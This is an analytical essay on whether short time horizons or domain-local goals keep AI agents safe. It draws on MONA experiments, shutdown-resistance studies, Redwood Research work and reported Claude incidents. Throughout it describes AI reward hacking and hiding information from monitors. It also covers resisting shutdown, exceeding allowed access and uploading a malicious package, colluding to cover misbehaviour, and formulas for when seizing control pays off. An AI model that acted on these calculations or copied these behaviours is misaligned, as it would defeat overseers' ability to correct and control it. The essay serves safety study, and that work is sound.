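The formula doesn't depend on how the program got the gas. If the program lied to the supplier or broke into the supplier's ordering system and got the same two extra grams, training would push it just as hard toward doing so again, and the supplier's losses wouldn't count against it.

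Under the time limit, training gives no reward or penalty for effects that come after the reward is calculated. Under the spatial limit, it gives none for effects that stay outside the greenhouse, but it rewards effects that travel through the outside and return to the greenhouse before the reward is calculated.

Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent whose reward is the profit it makes by operating a computer. It discovers it can make money by sending people ransomware, which locks their files until they pay. The victims are outside the domain, but their payments arrive inside it, so training reinforces the attack. The developers might add a scanner for malicious code and penalize whatever it catches. Ordinary training could then teach the agent to compress the code so that the scanner misses it.

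### Three tests of MONA

Farquhar and colleagues proved that MONA removes an agent's reasons to control later rewards, and they also tested whether it prevents cheating that spans several steps. They compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning in three artificial settings. Both methods used the same rewards, but only ordinary training let rewards from later steps affect updates to earlier actions.

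In the first setting, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash solved Python problems. It first wrote ten tests for a problem. Another copy of the model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The first copy then wrote code and was rewarded for the share of its own tests that the code passed, minus a penalty for length. The researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training would have something to improve. They trained it on 649 problems and ran each method ten times.

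After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent had learned to write trivial tests. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then wrote code that returned its input unchanged. It scored well on its own tests but badly on good tests it hadn't seen. The MONA agent earned less training reward, but its programs did better on the unseen tests. Its code score never affected the updates to its test writing, so it gained nothing from making the tests easy.

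In the second setting, the same model reviewed loan applications. It summarized each application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan based only on the summary. A monitor penalized any summary that hinted at nationality. The researchers built the data so that income and expenses predicted the correct answer 70 percent of the time and nationality predicted it every time. A right answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best possible average reward without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3, or 0.4.

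The MONA agent scored roughly 0.4. The ordinary agent scored higher because it had learned to describe English applicants, whose loans it should reject, more negatively than Welsh ones with the same finances. The monitor found almost nothing to penalize in either agent's summaries. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply and the MONA agent's barely changed. In one run they accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them, and the ordinary agent still hid the information in its tone. Its use of tone therefore doesn't show that the monitor taught it to hide nationality. Farquhar and colleagues think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality.

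The third setting was the 16-square grid world in which an agent can block a camera and push a second box into the hole. The agent earned 1 for each box and lost 0.01 for each step. With a one-step horizon and accurate approval, it pushed in one box, as its designers wanted, while agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. When blocking the camera took more boxes, and so more steps, agents needed a longer horizon to learn to cheat. Farquhar and colleagues also started MONA training with an agent that always cheated, and it learned to stop, so MONA does more than keep an agent from discovering the trick.

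These settings were simple, and two of them had only two steps. Another experiment with agents bidding against each other in auctions was inconclusive because ordinary training never produced the stable collusion that MONA was supposed to prevent. Cheating within one step also remained possible. For example, an agent in the programming task could write code that recognizes each test and prints the expected answer. The ransomware attack would also remain possible if the agent could carry it out in one step.

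### When approval depends on outcomes

Farquhar and colleagues then changed how they approved the loan summaries. They gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model, one that training no longer updated, and let it decide on the loan. The quality of that decision became the approval for the summary. The agent's own later decisions still had no effect on the updates to its summaries, but the cheating came back. The agent learned to convey nationality through tone, and the frozen copy responded to it:

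summary → frozen copy's decision → approval

Because the approval now came after a consequence of the summary, the incentivized episode extended to include that consequence. As with the gas supplier, nobody rewarded the agent for influencing the frozen copy, but influencing it raised the agent's reward.

The agent seems to have learned a similar trick first under ordinary training. Early in the original loan experiment, a frozen copy could use the ordinary agent's slanted summaries nearly as well as the agent could. The agent became noticeably better than the frozen copy at reading the hints in its own summaries only later.

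### Training loops that reward effects across episodes

An earlier series of experiments showed that a training method can reward effects across episodes even when each update uses only the present reward. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, had a very simple agent play a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous choice:

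| | Cooperated last time | Defected last time |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate now | 0 | −1 |
| Defect now | ½ | −½ |

Defecting always raises the current step's reward by ½ and lowers the next step's by 1. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step, and one that always defects earns −½. If training rewards only the present step, the agent should learn to defect, and with plain REINFORCE it did.

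Carlsmith wonders why such an agent doesn't learn to cooperate, since a cooperative agent would often be in good episodes and training would strengthen whatever it did there. The formula for the email explains why it doesn't. Cooperating last time adds 1 to the reward whichever action the agent takes now, so it doesn't change the difference *R*₁ − *R*₀. Suppose the agent cooperates with probability 0.8. In good episodes, the extra 1 pushes it toward cooperating four times as often as toward defecting, but each push toward cooperating is only a quarter as strong (0.2 compared with 0.8), so the pushes cancel out on average.

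Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which trains many copies of an agent at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. They judged each copy by its reward on the last step before the replacement. A copy that had cooperated one step earlier had an advantage, so the replacement process often selected cooperators, especially from large populations, even though each copy's own learning updates were still completely short-sighted.

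Cooperation also appeared without an outer loop. In *Q-learning*, an agent keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action and usually picks the action with the higher estimate. It tends to repeat its previous action, so it mostly sees the reward for cooperating after it has cooperated, which is 0, and the reward for defecting after it has defected, which is −½. This makes cooperating look better than it is. In three of the five runs shown, the agent kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time.

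Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the effect by moving the copies between separate environments at every step, so that one copy's cooperation benefited another. This nearly eliminated cooperation in most of the prisoner's dilemma tests. The swapping didn't work in a simulated news service, where population-based training had made the recommendations more accurate but had also changed readers' interests faster and further.

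These results show that developers can lengthen the incentivized episode without noticing, but not how often this happens with large models. The prisoner's dilemma agent, for example, had only one parameter. Carlsmith expects that outer loops will often apply much weaker pressure than ordinary updates. *Non-myopia stories*, a forum post on why an AI might come to care about what happens beyond its episode, points out that engineers run an informal outer loop whenever they try several training setups and keep the best. Nobody yet knows whether this selection is strong enough to matter.

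### Goals that outlast the episode

Even if the incentivized episode ends at six o'clock, the program may learn a goal that extends past then. Training selects for behavior that earns reward, and different goals can produce the same behavior. Carlsmith's example is a model that earns reward for the gold coins it collects within ten minutes. It could learn to want as many coins as possible over all time, because a model with that goal would also collect coins during those ten minutes. Similarly, evolution has never selected people by the results of their actions a trillion years later, yet some people try to affect what happens then.

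*Non-myopia stories* describes an AI that is rewarded each evening for the stamps it collected that day. The goal of collecting stamps may be easier to learn than the goal of collecting them until 11:59 tonight, because it has no deadline to learn. A language model might also imitate a person or fictional character who plans years ahead.

Developers may encourage long-term goals on purpose. If they want a model to raise a company's profit over several years, they can't wait years for each reward, so they may reward actions they expect to be profitable. The model could learn to please whoever judges its actions, or it could learn to care about the profit itself. Carlsmith worries that such judgments are too imprecise to control which long-term goal the model learns. For example, a supervisor may be able to tell that a plan will make money in three years but not that it will also harm other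 people.

Carlsmith also thinks longer episodes make a model somewhat more likely to develop goals that extend beyond the episode, because they give it practice in thinking about the future. He describes part of this view as a hazy intuition.

The most worrying route to a longer time horizon in *Non-myopia stories* involves pretense. Suppose training rewards an AI for collecting stamps of every color, but the AI wants only blue ones. If it cares only about today, it passes up other colors and earns less reward. If it cares about blue stamps forever, it may earn more reward by collecting every color during training so that its developers don't change its goal, and then pursue blue stamps later. Training could therefore raise the AI's reward by lengthening its time horizon, or by making it want stamps of every color. The post argues that lengthening the horizon might be the easier change, but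 gives no experiment to support this.

The main counterargument is that training penalizes a long-term goal whenever it leads a model to give up reward now. An AI that skips today's stamps to prepare for next year's loses today's reward. A long-term goal can survive training only if it rarely causes such losses or makes up for them, as in the blue stamp case. A commenter on the post also doubted that this training would produce an AI that maximizes stamps at all. It might instead produce a collection of habits that earned stamps in the past, with no single goal that could be long-term or short-term.

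Limiting the reward in space, like limiting it in time, doesn't guarantee the same limit on the goal. A program trained in one greenhouse earns the same reward whether its goal is to grow tomatoes there or everywhere, as long as it can affect only that greenhouse. Even if training produces the intended local goal, the program may already have practiced controlling its supplier.

### Measuring reward-seeking

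A model may also learn to pursue the reward itself. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by OpenAI and the evaluation organization Apollo Research, tests how far a model's behavior depends on what it believes its grader rewards, which it calls *reward-seeking*. In one example, a user asks a model for a random odd number, but a stray block of data suggests that the grader rewards even numbers, and the model answers 4.

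A model may distrust what it reads in a prompt, so the researchers changed its beliefs by training it on invented news articles, textbooks and papers. They trained the first of two copies of each model to believe that the grader prefers a certain coding style and that OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite, and the second to believe the reverse. The *grader gap* is the difference in how often the two copies use that style. If the first copy used it in 80 percent of its answers and the second in 30 percent, the gap would be 50 points in the grader's favor. Setting the grader against another authority helps rule out a general preference for the style as the explanation.

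Højmark and colleagues applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run that had no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow as reinforcement learning went on. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as the user and OpenAI's leadership, the gap stayed small. Beliefs about what the grader rewarded also affected the late version's honesty much more than the early version's. In one test, the late version had to promise not to use a tool it needed for its task, and whether it kept the promise depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded.

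The measure also gave sensible results on models with known habits. A version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that another group had trained to cheat for reward had an average gap of 86 points on one coding style, compared with 33 for the original.

This is good evidence that training can make a model attend to its grader as well as its assigned task, but it doesn't show how far ahead the model cares. The definition covers both a model that wants a high score for its own sake and one that wants it so that developers won't modify it. Both could produce the same grader gap, but the first model's horizon could end when it gets the score, while the second needs a goal that outlasts the episode.

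### Bounded tasks and real websites

In autumn 2026, the AI company Anthropic published several accounts of its Claude models acting outside their assigned tasks. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four kinds of action. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

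Getting around a fee to reach data looks like the supplies route, because the agent uses something outside its task to complete it. The form is harder to explain this way, because it isn't clear how it would have helped with any task. According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 told a local police department that it might have information about a homicide.

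An earlier and more serious group of incidents shows the route in more detail. In cybersecurity exercises, Claude models had to find a secret piece of data on a simulated network. The instructions said that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. One model, Claude Mythos 5, opened an email account and uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a real company's database:

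email account → malicious package → credentials → company's database

*An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs when the UK AI Security Institute tested it with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had a goal beyond its assigned exercise. A short horizon wouldn't necessarily have kept the model within scope, because each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of work, and everything the model did outside that scope could still be useful before the run ended.

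The incidents show that giving an agent a narrow task doesn't confine its actions to that task, but they don't show that the agents cared about nothing else. An internal research model stopped its attack when it realized that its target was real, although it usually continued when Anthropic reran parts of the exercise. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack. A purely domain-local agent would have no reason to respond to either fact unless it affected the exercise. The instructions also didn't specify which systems were off limits, so some of the models may have misunderstood where the exercise ended.

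The models' statements while working can't resolve this question. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic largely believed such statements at first, but later concluded that the reasoning was biased toward continuing the task. Clearer evidence that the internet was real had little effect on the model's actions until that evidence was unambiguous.

How much training contributed is also uncertain. Rewarding a model only for completing its exercise would reinforce actions outside the exercise that help complete it, which fits what happened. But Anthropic found no single cause of the biased reasoning, which didn't become more common during the training runs it examined. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for two newer models. Anthropic thinks changes to its training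 environments explain the improvement. It also found that adding more exercises designed to teach good conduct reduced biased reasoning in a separate test.

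## Which safety arguments hold for each limit

Designers limit an agent's goal because they worry that the agent will fight for control of its off switch, gather power, wait for a chance to defect, conspire with other copies, want more than anyone can give it, or ruin whatever it doesn't care about. A short horizon seems to help with all of these. Redwood Research's analysis of *fitness-seeking* AIs, which want above all to do well in training and evaluation, contains several of the arguments for short horizons. A typical fitness-seeker wants only a high reward for its current episode. Redwood thinks such AIs are dangerous, but safer than *schemers*, whose long-term goals require control of the whole world's resources. Some of its reasons apply equally to an agent with a domain-local goal, while others depend entirely on the short horizon.

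### Shutdown

Suppose an agent earns 1 at every step while it is running. There is a probability of 0.1 that its owner will switch it off after step 20. The agent can prevent this by disabling the switch at the start, which costs it 2. If *H* is the last step that counts, and *H* is later than 20, a shutdown would lose the agent *H* − 20. Before the cost, disabling the switch therefore gains it

0.1 × (*H* − 20).

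If *H* is 20 or less, the gain is zero.

| Last step that counts | Gain from disabling the switch | Gain minus the cost of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | −2 |
| 30 | 1 | −1 |
| 100 | 8 | 6 |

With a horizon of 10 steps, the shutdown comes too late to affect the agent's utility, so the agent would have no reason to disable the switch even if it lost nothing by doing so. With a horizon of 30, it has a control incentive on the switch, but disabling it would lose more utility than it gains. A method that lost only 0.5 would change the agent's choice. With a horizon of 41 or more, the agent gains overall from disabling the switch, even with the original method.

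Now give the agent a domain-local goal. Say that each 1 is a tomato grown in the greenhouse, and that the switch is in an office across town. The calculation stays the same, because the location of the switch was never part of it. The agent needs no opinion about the office to care whether it keeps running:

agent → switch → agent keeps running → tomatoes

If the greenhouse will stand for 1,000 steps and the goal has no earlier deadline, the agent gains 98 by disabling the switch. Moving the switch into the greenhouse would not change this.

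A program can avoid shutdown without breaking a switch. *Human Control* (2023) models the AI's decision to obey a shutdown request separately from the shutdown itself, which is complete only if any subagents have stopped too. An earlier decision by the AI can also affect the human who makes the request. The greenhouse program could talk the owner out of the request, disobey it, or leave a copy running elsewhere.

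The philosopher Elliott Thornley proves in *The Shutdown Problem* that more patient agents will sacrifice more to manipulate a shutdown button. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out another of Thornley's theorems. Under six conditions, an agent will prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and will press the button itself if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button pressed. An agent whose horizon comes before the shutdown has no preference either way, so the theorem does not imply that it will do either. The greenhouse program prefers the button unpressed, so under the same conditions it will prevent it from being pressed.

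One of the six conditions is that the agent cares only about what results, not about whether it has tampered with the button. A domain-local goal meets this condition if the button and any tampering are outside the domain. Thorstad notes that some natural ways to avoid Thornley's conclusion involve rejecting this condition. A designer who chose one of them would have to make the program care about how it treats a switch across town, so its goal would no longer be limited to the greenhouse.

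Thorstad's point about robbing a bank also applies to shutdown, since an agent's other goals may outweigh its reason to resist. A catastrophe would badly set back many goals, so an agent with such goals could have good reason to let people stop it from causing one. But a purely domain-local agent has no goals outside the greenhouse to weigh against survival.

Language models can resist shutdown even when their task is narrow. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues asked thirteen models to work through a list of math problems, then warned them that requesting the next problem would run a script to shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got around the shutdown 88 to 95 percent of the time. Finishing the list was apparently reason enough to keep running. But an instruction to allow the shutdown cut the rate to 2 percent for o3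 and zero for GPT-5, though only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three models by explaining how to shut down. These models evidently gave weight to clear instructions as well as to the task, which a purely task-limited agent would not.

### Discounting the years after a shutdown

A discount factor protects the switch less reliably than a cut-off. If the agent in the example counts all future steps but discounts them, it gains about 0.12 from disabling the switch with γ = 0.9 and about 8.2 with γ = 0.99. It would give up the 2 needed to disable the switch in the second case but not the first. If a method required giving up only 0.1, the agent would use it in both cases.

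Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, studies an agent that people may shut down with probability *p* at every step. If it cooperates, its expected reward, in units of one step's reward, is

1/(1 − γ(1 − *p*)).

It can instead seize control, which in this model always succeeds. The agent then pays a cost *C*, earns nothing during that step, and is safe forever after, for a total of

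γ/(1 − γ) − *C*.

If *C* is zero, seizing control is better whenever γ is above (1 − √*p*)/(1 − *p*). With a 1 percent chance of shutdown per step, that threshold is about 0.91. An agent with γ = 0.99 facing the same risk would give up almost 49 steps' worth of reward to eliminate it. An agent with γ = 0.5 wouldn't seize control even if *C* were zero and the chance of shutdown were 50 percent per step.

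That last result about short-sighted agents depends on the assumption that seizing control takes a whole step. If the agent could seize control without missing any work, its expected reward would rise from 1.33 to 2, so it would give up as much as 0.67 in reward to do so. If the cut-off comes before the shutdown takes effect, the agent gains nothing by seizing control, even if it misses no work.

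### Override as a cost on almost any goal

The example is a special case of an argument in Clark (2026), *The Veto Variable*. Clark considers an agent that has to keep running for a while to achieve its goal, and treats the goal as settled, meaning it sees nothing useful in human correction. People who might override the agent then lower its expected success, whatever it wants. If *v* is the probability of an override and *L* is the loss it would cause, the expected loss is

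*d* = *vL*.

With a horizon of 100, this is 0.1 × 80, or 8, which is exactly what the agent gains by disabling the switch.

Clark treats goals that by their nature require people to exist and do well as a separate case. Growing tomatoes is not such a goal, so the argument fully covers the greenhouse program. Clark also exempts an agent whose planning horizon is shorter than the time its goal needs, because such an agent never takes the veto into account. That reasoning holds for an override that takes effect after the horizon, but the one-hour program still has a reason to prevent a shutdown at half past twelve, which falls within its hour.

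Clark is careful to say that the argument gives the direction of the incentive and not its size. What the agent does about it depends on what each response costs. It could accept the risk, make itself indispensable, influence the people who hold the switch, or take away their power. An agent that tries to escape the switch may also provoke the very shutdown it fears. Suppose there is a probability *c* that the owner catches the agent disabling the switch, repairs it, and switches the agent off after step 20. Compared with leaving the switch alone, trying to disable it now gains the agent

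(0.1 − *c*)(*H* − 20) − 2.

With a horizon of 100, the attempt is worthwhile only if *c* is below 0.075. This threshold rises toward 0.1 as the horizon gets longer. An agent with an open-ended goal will therefore try whenever its chance of getting caught is slightly lower than the chance of shutdown it faces anyway. Good supervision can deter such an agent, but someone has to keep it good for as long as the goal lasts.

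An agent that depends on people has a further reason not to get rid of them. As Clark points out, it would lose the power, hardware and maintenance they supply. For example, a greenhouse program that needs gas has a reason to keep the gas company in business. This protects suppliers in general, but not the one person who holds the switch, and the protection weakens as the agent learns to do without suppliers.

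An agent can also have a reason to welcome being shut down. If it is unsure of its goal, it may take a shutdown as evidence that it was doing the wrong thing. Even a greenhouse program that is sure of its goal may want someone to stop it from accidentally overheating the plants. But a domain-local agent values only corrections that help its domain. If the owner switches off the greenhouse program because it is defrauding the gas supplier, the shutdown corrects nothing the program cares about. People would often want to stop such a program because of what it was doing outside its domain, and it has no reason of its own to welcome that intervention.

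Clark also tested whether AI systems can work this out for themselves by giving eight leading models the premises and asking what follows. In 76 of 79 answers, the models concluded that a possible override lowers the agent's expected success, and in 60, that the agent has a reason to make an override less likely or less damaging. The models can evidently follow the argument, but the test doesn't measure whether any of them would act on it.

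### Power that takes time to pay off

Power usually costs something now and pays off later, which is why a short horizon makes it less attractive. Suppose the greenhouse program can neglect its plants for 10 steps while it takes over a second power supply. It earns nothing during those steps and 1.5 instead of 1 at every later one. This is worthwhile only if

1.5 × (*H* − 10) > *H*,

which means a horizon of more than 30 steps.

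But suppose a more capable program could take over the supply in 2 steps. It would then gain from the takeover with any horizon longer than 6 steps. The same horizon therefore rules out less as the agent gets faster, and a designer who chose 20 steps for the slow program would have to choose a shorter horizon for the fast one.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* applies similar reasoning to a takeover. If developers reward an AI as soon as it has built a single training environment, it probably can't disempower humans before the reward arrives. Redwood later suggested dividing large projects among many AIs with small tasks and separate rewards, while accepting that they would then work together less well. The tasks have to be small in that they leave little time and opportunity for anything else. A task that concerns only one greenhouse still leaves plenty of both if it lasts thirty years.

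If the agent's goal is limited in space instead of time, the second power supply stays useful for as long as the greenhouse stands, even though the supply is outside. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's resource theorems describe cases in which every optimal plan takes something from a region the agent doesn't value. The argument that the limit removes the incentive to acquire outside resources therefore fails unless the domain already has all it needs or a designer has sealed it.

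Thorstad, who doubts that a reason to gather power leads to catastrophe, objects that some well-known theorems by Alex Turner and colleagues support conclusions only about avoiding shutdown. The theorems also concern what most rearrangements of an agent's values would favor, which Thorstad thinks is little evidence of how any particular agent will behave. For a domain-local goal, a designer can more usefully ask what this greenhouse lacks and where the program could get it.

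### Good behavior now, defection later

An agent that means to defect later has to care about what happens later. Suppose honest work earns an agent 1 per step and cheating earns 2. Developers watch the first 20 steps, and if they see any cheating, they replace the agent after step 20. Afterward, nobody watches. The agent can cheat from the start, or behave well for 20 steps and then cheat:

| Last step that counts | Cheat from the start | Wait, then cheat |
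|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 100 | 40 | 180 |

The agent with a horizon of 10 cheats in full view of its developers because the replacement comes too late to matter to it, while the agent with a horizon of 100 waits. Redwood expects many fitness-seekers to behave like the first agent and so reveal themselves before they are very dangerous. They care about the current episode, which will end too soon for them to wait for a better opportunity. They also have little reason to sabotage the safety of future AI systems, since any benefit would arrive too late.

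Redwood describes a way to use this, which it calls an *honest test*. Developers truthfully offer an AI full control of its own weights and training process inside an isolated container, and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. An AI that cares only about its current reward should do so even if it knows that developers may then decide not to deploy it. But the AI might not believe the offer. Training against the results may also produce an AI that has learned to distrust such offers, or what Redwood calls an *influence-seeker*. An influence-seeker will give up reward now because it wants to keep shaping how the AI behaves in deployment, so in practice it has a long horizon and a reason to hide.

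The argument fails for a domain limit. If the payoffs in the table are tomatoes from one greenhouse and the goal has no deadline, the program does better by waiting. An honest test might not expose it either. The program has nothing to gain in the container, since its tomatoes grow somewhere else, and it could lose the job of running the greenhouse if it misbehaves in the test.

### Collusion between instances

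Companies run many copies of one AI at once, and some safety methods use one copy to monitor another. Redwood Research calls an AI's actions *terminal allies* if they work toward the same thing unconditionally. For an AI that wants reward in its current episode, these are the actions that share that reward. A monitor that earns a separate reward gains nothing by hiding another copy's misbehavior and risks a low score if developers find out, so it would willingly report the other copy.

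Redwood doesn't expect this to hold forever. If an attack is so subtle that developers wouldn't recognize it, the monitor gains nothing by reporting it. The copy under observation might also promise to reward the monitor after a takeover. And if developers give one reward for the combined work of many conversations, the copies in those conversations are allies.

Part of this argument also holds for a domain limit. A program that values only the tomatoes in the Smiths' greenhouse has no reason of its own to help the program that runs the Joneses' greenhouse. In this respect, separate domains work like separate episodes. Two programs that both wanted tomatoes everywhere would already have a reason to help each other.

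Two programs with lasting goals can trade favors. Suppose that at every step, each can cover up the other's misbehavior, which lowers its own score by 1 and raises the other's by 3. If each program counts only the present step, neither covers for the other. If neither goal has a deadline, each can adopt the rule of covering for the other as long as the other has always done the same. Both then gain 2 per step, and a program that stopped would gain an extra 1 once and lose 2 at every later step. A known last step can undo this arrangement, because neither program has a reason to cover for the other at that step. Neither then has anything to lose by stopping one step earlier, and the same reasoning applies to every step before that.

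Designers also have to keep the domains separate. If copies of an agent take turns running the same greenhouse, and a domain limit is the only limit on their goals, they all have the same goal, including the copies that will start work next year. That gives them a reason to cooperate. A short horizon would give Monday's copy a different goal from Tuesday's.

### A small stake and what it costs to satisfy

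If an AI wants only a high score, developers can give it one. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* recommends that developers consider giving an AI nearly everything it wants that takes few resources to provide, as long as they don't catch it undermining their control, plus a small bonus for good work.

To see how this changes the AI's incentives, suppose it values full reward at 1 and no reward at 0. Developers promise it 0.99 for cooperating, and it thinks they will keep the promise with probability *q*. If it rebels, it gets 1 with probability *s* and otherwise nothing. Rebelling is better only if

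*s* > 0.99*q*.

If the AI is 95 percent sure that its developers will give it what it wants, it prefers to rebel only when its chance of success is above 94 percent. If it expected nothing from them, it would prefer to rebel given any chance of success.

The part of the argument that relies on the agent having a small stake can also hold for a domain-local goal, even without a deadline. One greenhouse holds a limited number of plants, so an owner who promised to supply all the gas and electricity they could use would almost fully satisfy the program's goal. An agent that wanted tomatoes everywhere could never get enough.

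However, the promise has to last as long as the goal does. Suppose the program wants the greenhouse to run without interruption, and thinks there is a 1 percent chance each year that the owner will stop paying. If the goal lasts one year, *q* is 0.99, and the program prefers to rebel only if it has at least a 98 percent chance of success. If the goal lasts thirty years, the program has to trust the owner for much longer, even though the greenhouse is no bigger, so *q* falls to about 0.74 and a 74 percent chance is enough.

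One advantage of a long-lasting goal is that the owner can make a deal to reward the program after checking its work. A program with a one-hour horizon has to receive its reward within the hour, before anyone can check its work thoroughly. A program whose goal covers the same greenhouse for thirty years can wait until next year for its gas, which leaves time for an audit.

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* gives conditions for deals with misaligned AIs. The AI shouldn't have a high chance of taking over or of building a successor that can. It needs some basic trust that the deal is not entirely made up, and satisfying its wants should take reasonably few resources. Redwood thinks the most important condition is that the AI doesn't want people to do things they find deeply abhorrent.

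Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) suggests making deals more attractive to an AI by training it to value each additional resource less than the one before. Such an AI would choose a certain $40 over an even chance of $100 or nothing, and by the same reasoning would choose a likely modest payment over a rebellion that is unlikely to succeed. This could help whether the AI's goals are limited in time or in space.

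A small stake doesn't stop an agent from taking control when that is the surest way to get what it wants. Redwood calls taking control for this reason *outcome enforcement*. Dividing the stake by a thousand divides both sides of the inequality above by a thousand, so the agent's choice stays the same. An agent with a tiny goal and no other concerns will take over a country to protect that goal if its chance of success is high enough. Redwood has some doubt that wanting reward in one episode would directly lead an AI to take over the entire world. But it thinks enforcement might still be more reliable than depending on people, who are unpredictable and may themselves be struggling for power. A domain-local agent could reason the same way, and would have to depend on those people for longer.

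Small stakes therefore help mainly because people have enough resources to give the agent what it wants. They also leave room for the agent's other motives to determine what it does. Once its reward is secure, an AI that wants reward but is otherwise helpful might concentrate on helping. Redwood warns that an AI with a hidden ambition might pursue that instead.

### What lies beyond the limit

A spatially local goal and a short time horizon each remove one motive for interfering with things the agent doesn't value. An agent that wants tomatoes everywhere has a reason to turn the town into greenhouses. An agent that cares about only one greenhouse doesn't want to reshape the town as an end in itself, and an agent with a one-hour horizon has no plans for next year. If the greatest danger is an agent that tries to remake the whole world to fit its goal, either limit is an improvement.

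Neither limit gives the agent a reason to take care. Redwood expects this to be a serious problem with fitness-seekers that do AI safety research. Such an AI tries to do well only in ways that someone might check, so its work may look thorough and still be bad. Redwood compares this to a Potemkin village. If developers grade a study on Friday, an AI that cares only about the grade has no reason to fix a flaw that nobody will notice until March, even if it has no wish to cause harm.

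A goal limited to certain people protects only those people. Clark examines whether an AI that correctly pursues the welfare of some population would still manipulate the few overseers who can override it. If the goal adds up everyone's welfare equally, and manipulation harms only the overseers, their losses count in proportion to their numbers. Clark's rough estimate is 20,000 overseers among 8.1 billion people, or about 2.5 in a million. The AI would then accept harm to all of them for any proportional gain in its goal larger than that. In a community of 10,000 people that includes 200 overseers, the figure rises to 2 percent. If the goal covers only the users of some product, and no overseer is a user, the AI gives no weight to the overseers' losses.

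A time horizon would leave out different people than a spatial limit would. An AI whose goal covered everyone's welfare until one o'clock would care about its overseers' welfare until one, and about nobody's afterward. To protect what lies beyond either limit, a designer has to extend the goal to cover it, for example by adding a penalty for damage there.

### What a designer has to check

To rely on a time horizon, a designer has to establish when the last event that can affect the agent's utility occurs. The agent must also be unable to postpone that moment, have the date right, and not act on bargains or correlations that the diagram leaves out. These conditions are hard to verify for a system that got its goal from training, but they all concern the agent. The designer doesn't need to know how the gas market works, because none of the connections between the greenhouse and the town can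 run backward in time.

To rely on a spatially local goal for safety, the designer has to know where the agent's concern ends and how the rest of the world connects to that region. Overlooking one connection, such as a neighbor's access to the power cable, can invalidate the safety argument. Whether the argument holds can also change while the agent and its goal stay the same, such as when someone signs a contract.

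But a short horizon may not last. Redwood worries that fitness-seeking motives are unstable while an AI is in use. One instance might acquire a long-term goal, by chance or because someone gave it an ambitious task, and then pass that goal to others through shared memory or messages. It would have a reason to recruit them, and instances that care only about their present reward would have little reason to keep future instances from changing. A domain-local goal with no deadline may be more stable, but only because an agent that wants tomatoes in thirty years has a reason to resist any change to its goal, including a correction.

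The table gives the result for each argument, assuming that the agent really has the goal its designer intended.

| Argument | Short horizon | Domain limit, no deadline |
|---|---|---|
| No reason to resist shutdown | Holds if the shutdown takes effect after the horizon | Fails if the agent can influence the shutdown |
| No reason to gather power | Holds for power that would pay off too late | Fails unless the domain is sealed or already has all it needs |
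| No reason to behave well now and defect later | Holds if the defection would pay off after the horizon | Fails |
| Little reason for instances to collude | Holds for separate rewards, unless someone makes a credible promise | Weakens, because agents with separate domains can still trade favors |
| Small stake, cheap to satisfy | Holds until taking control is the surer way to get it | Survives for the amount, but weakens as the goal lasts longer |
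| Protection of what lies beyond the limit | Fails | Fails |
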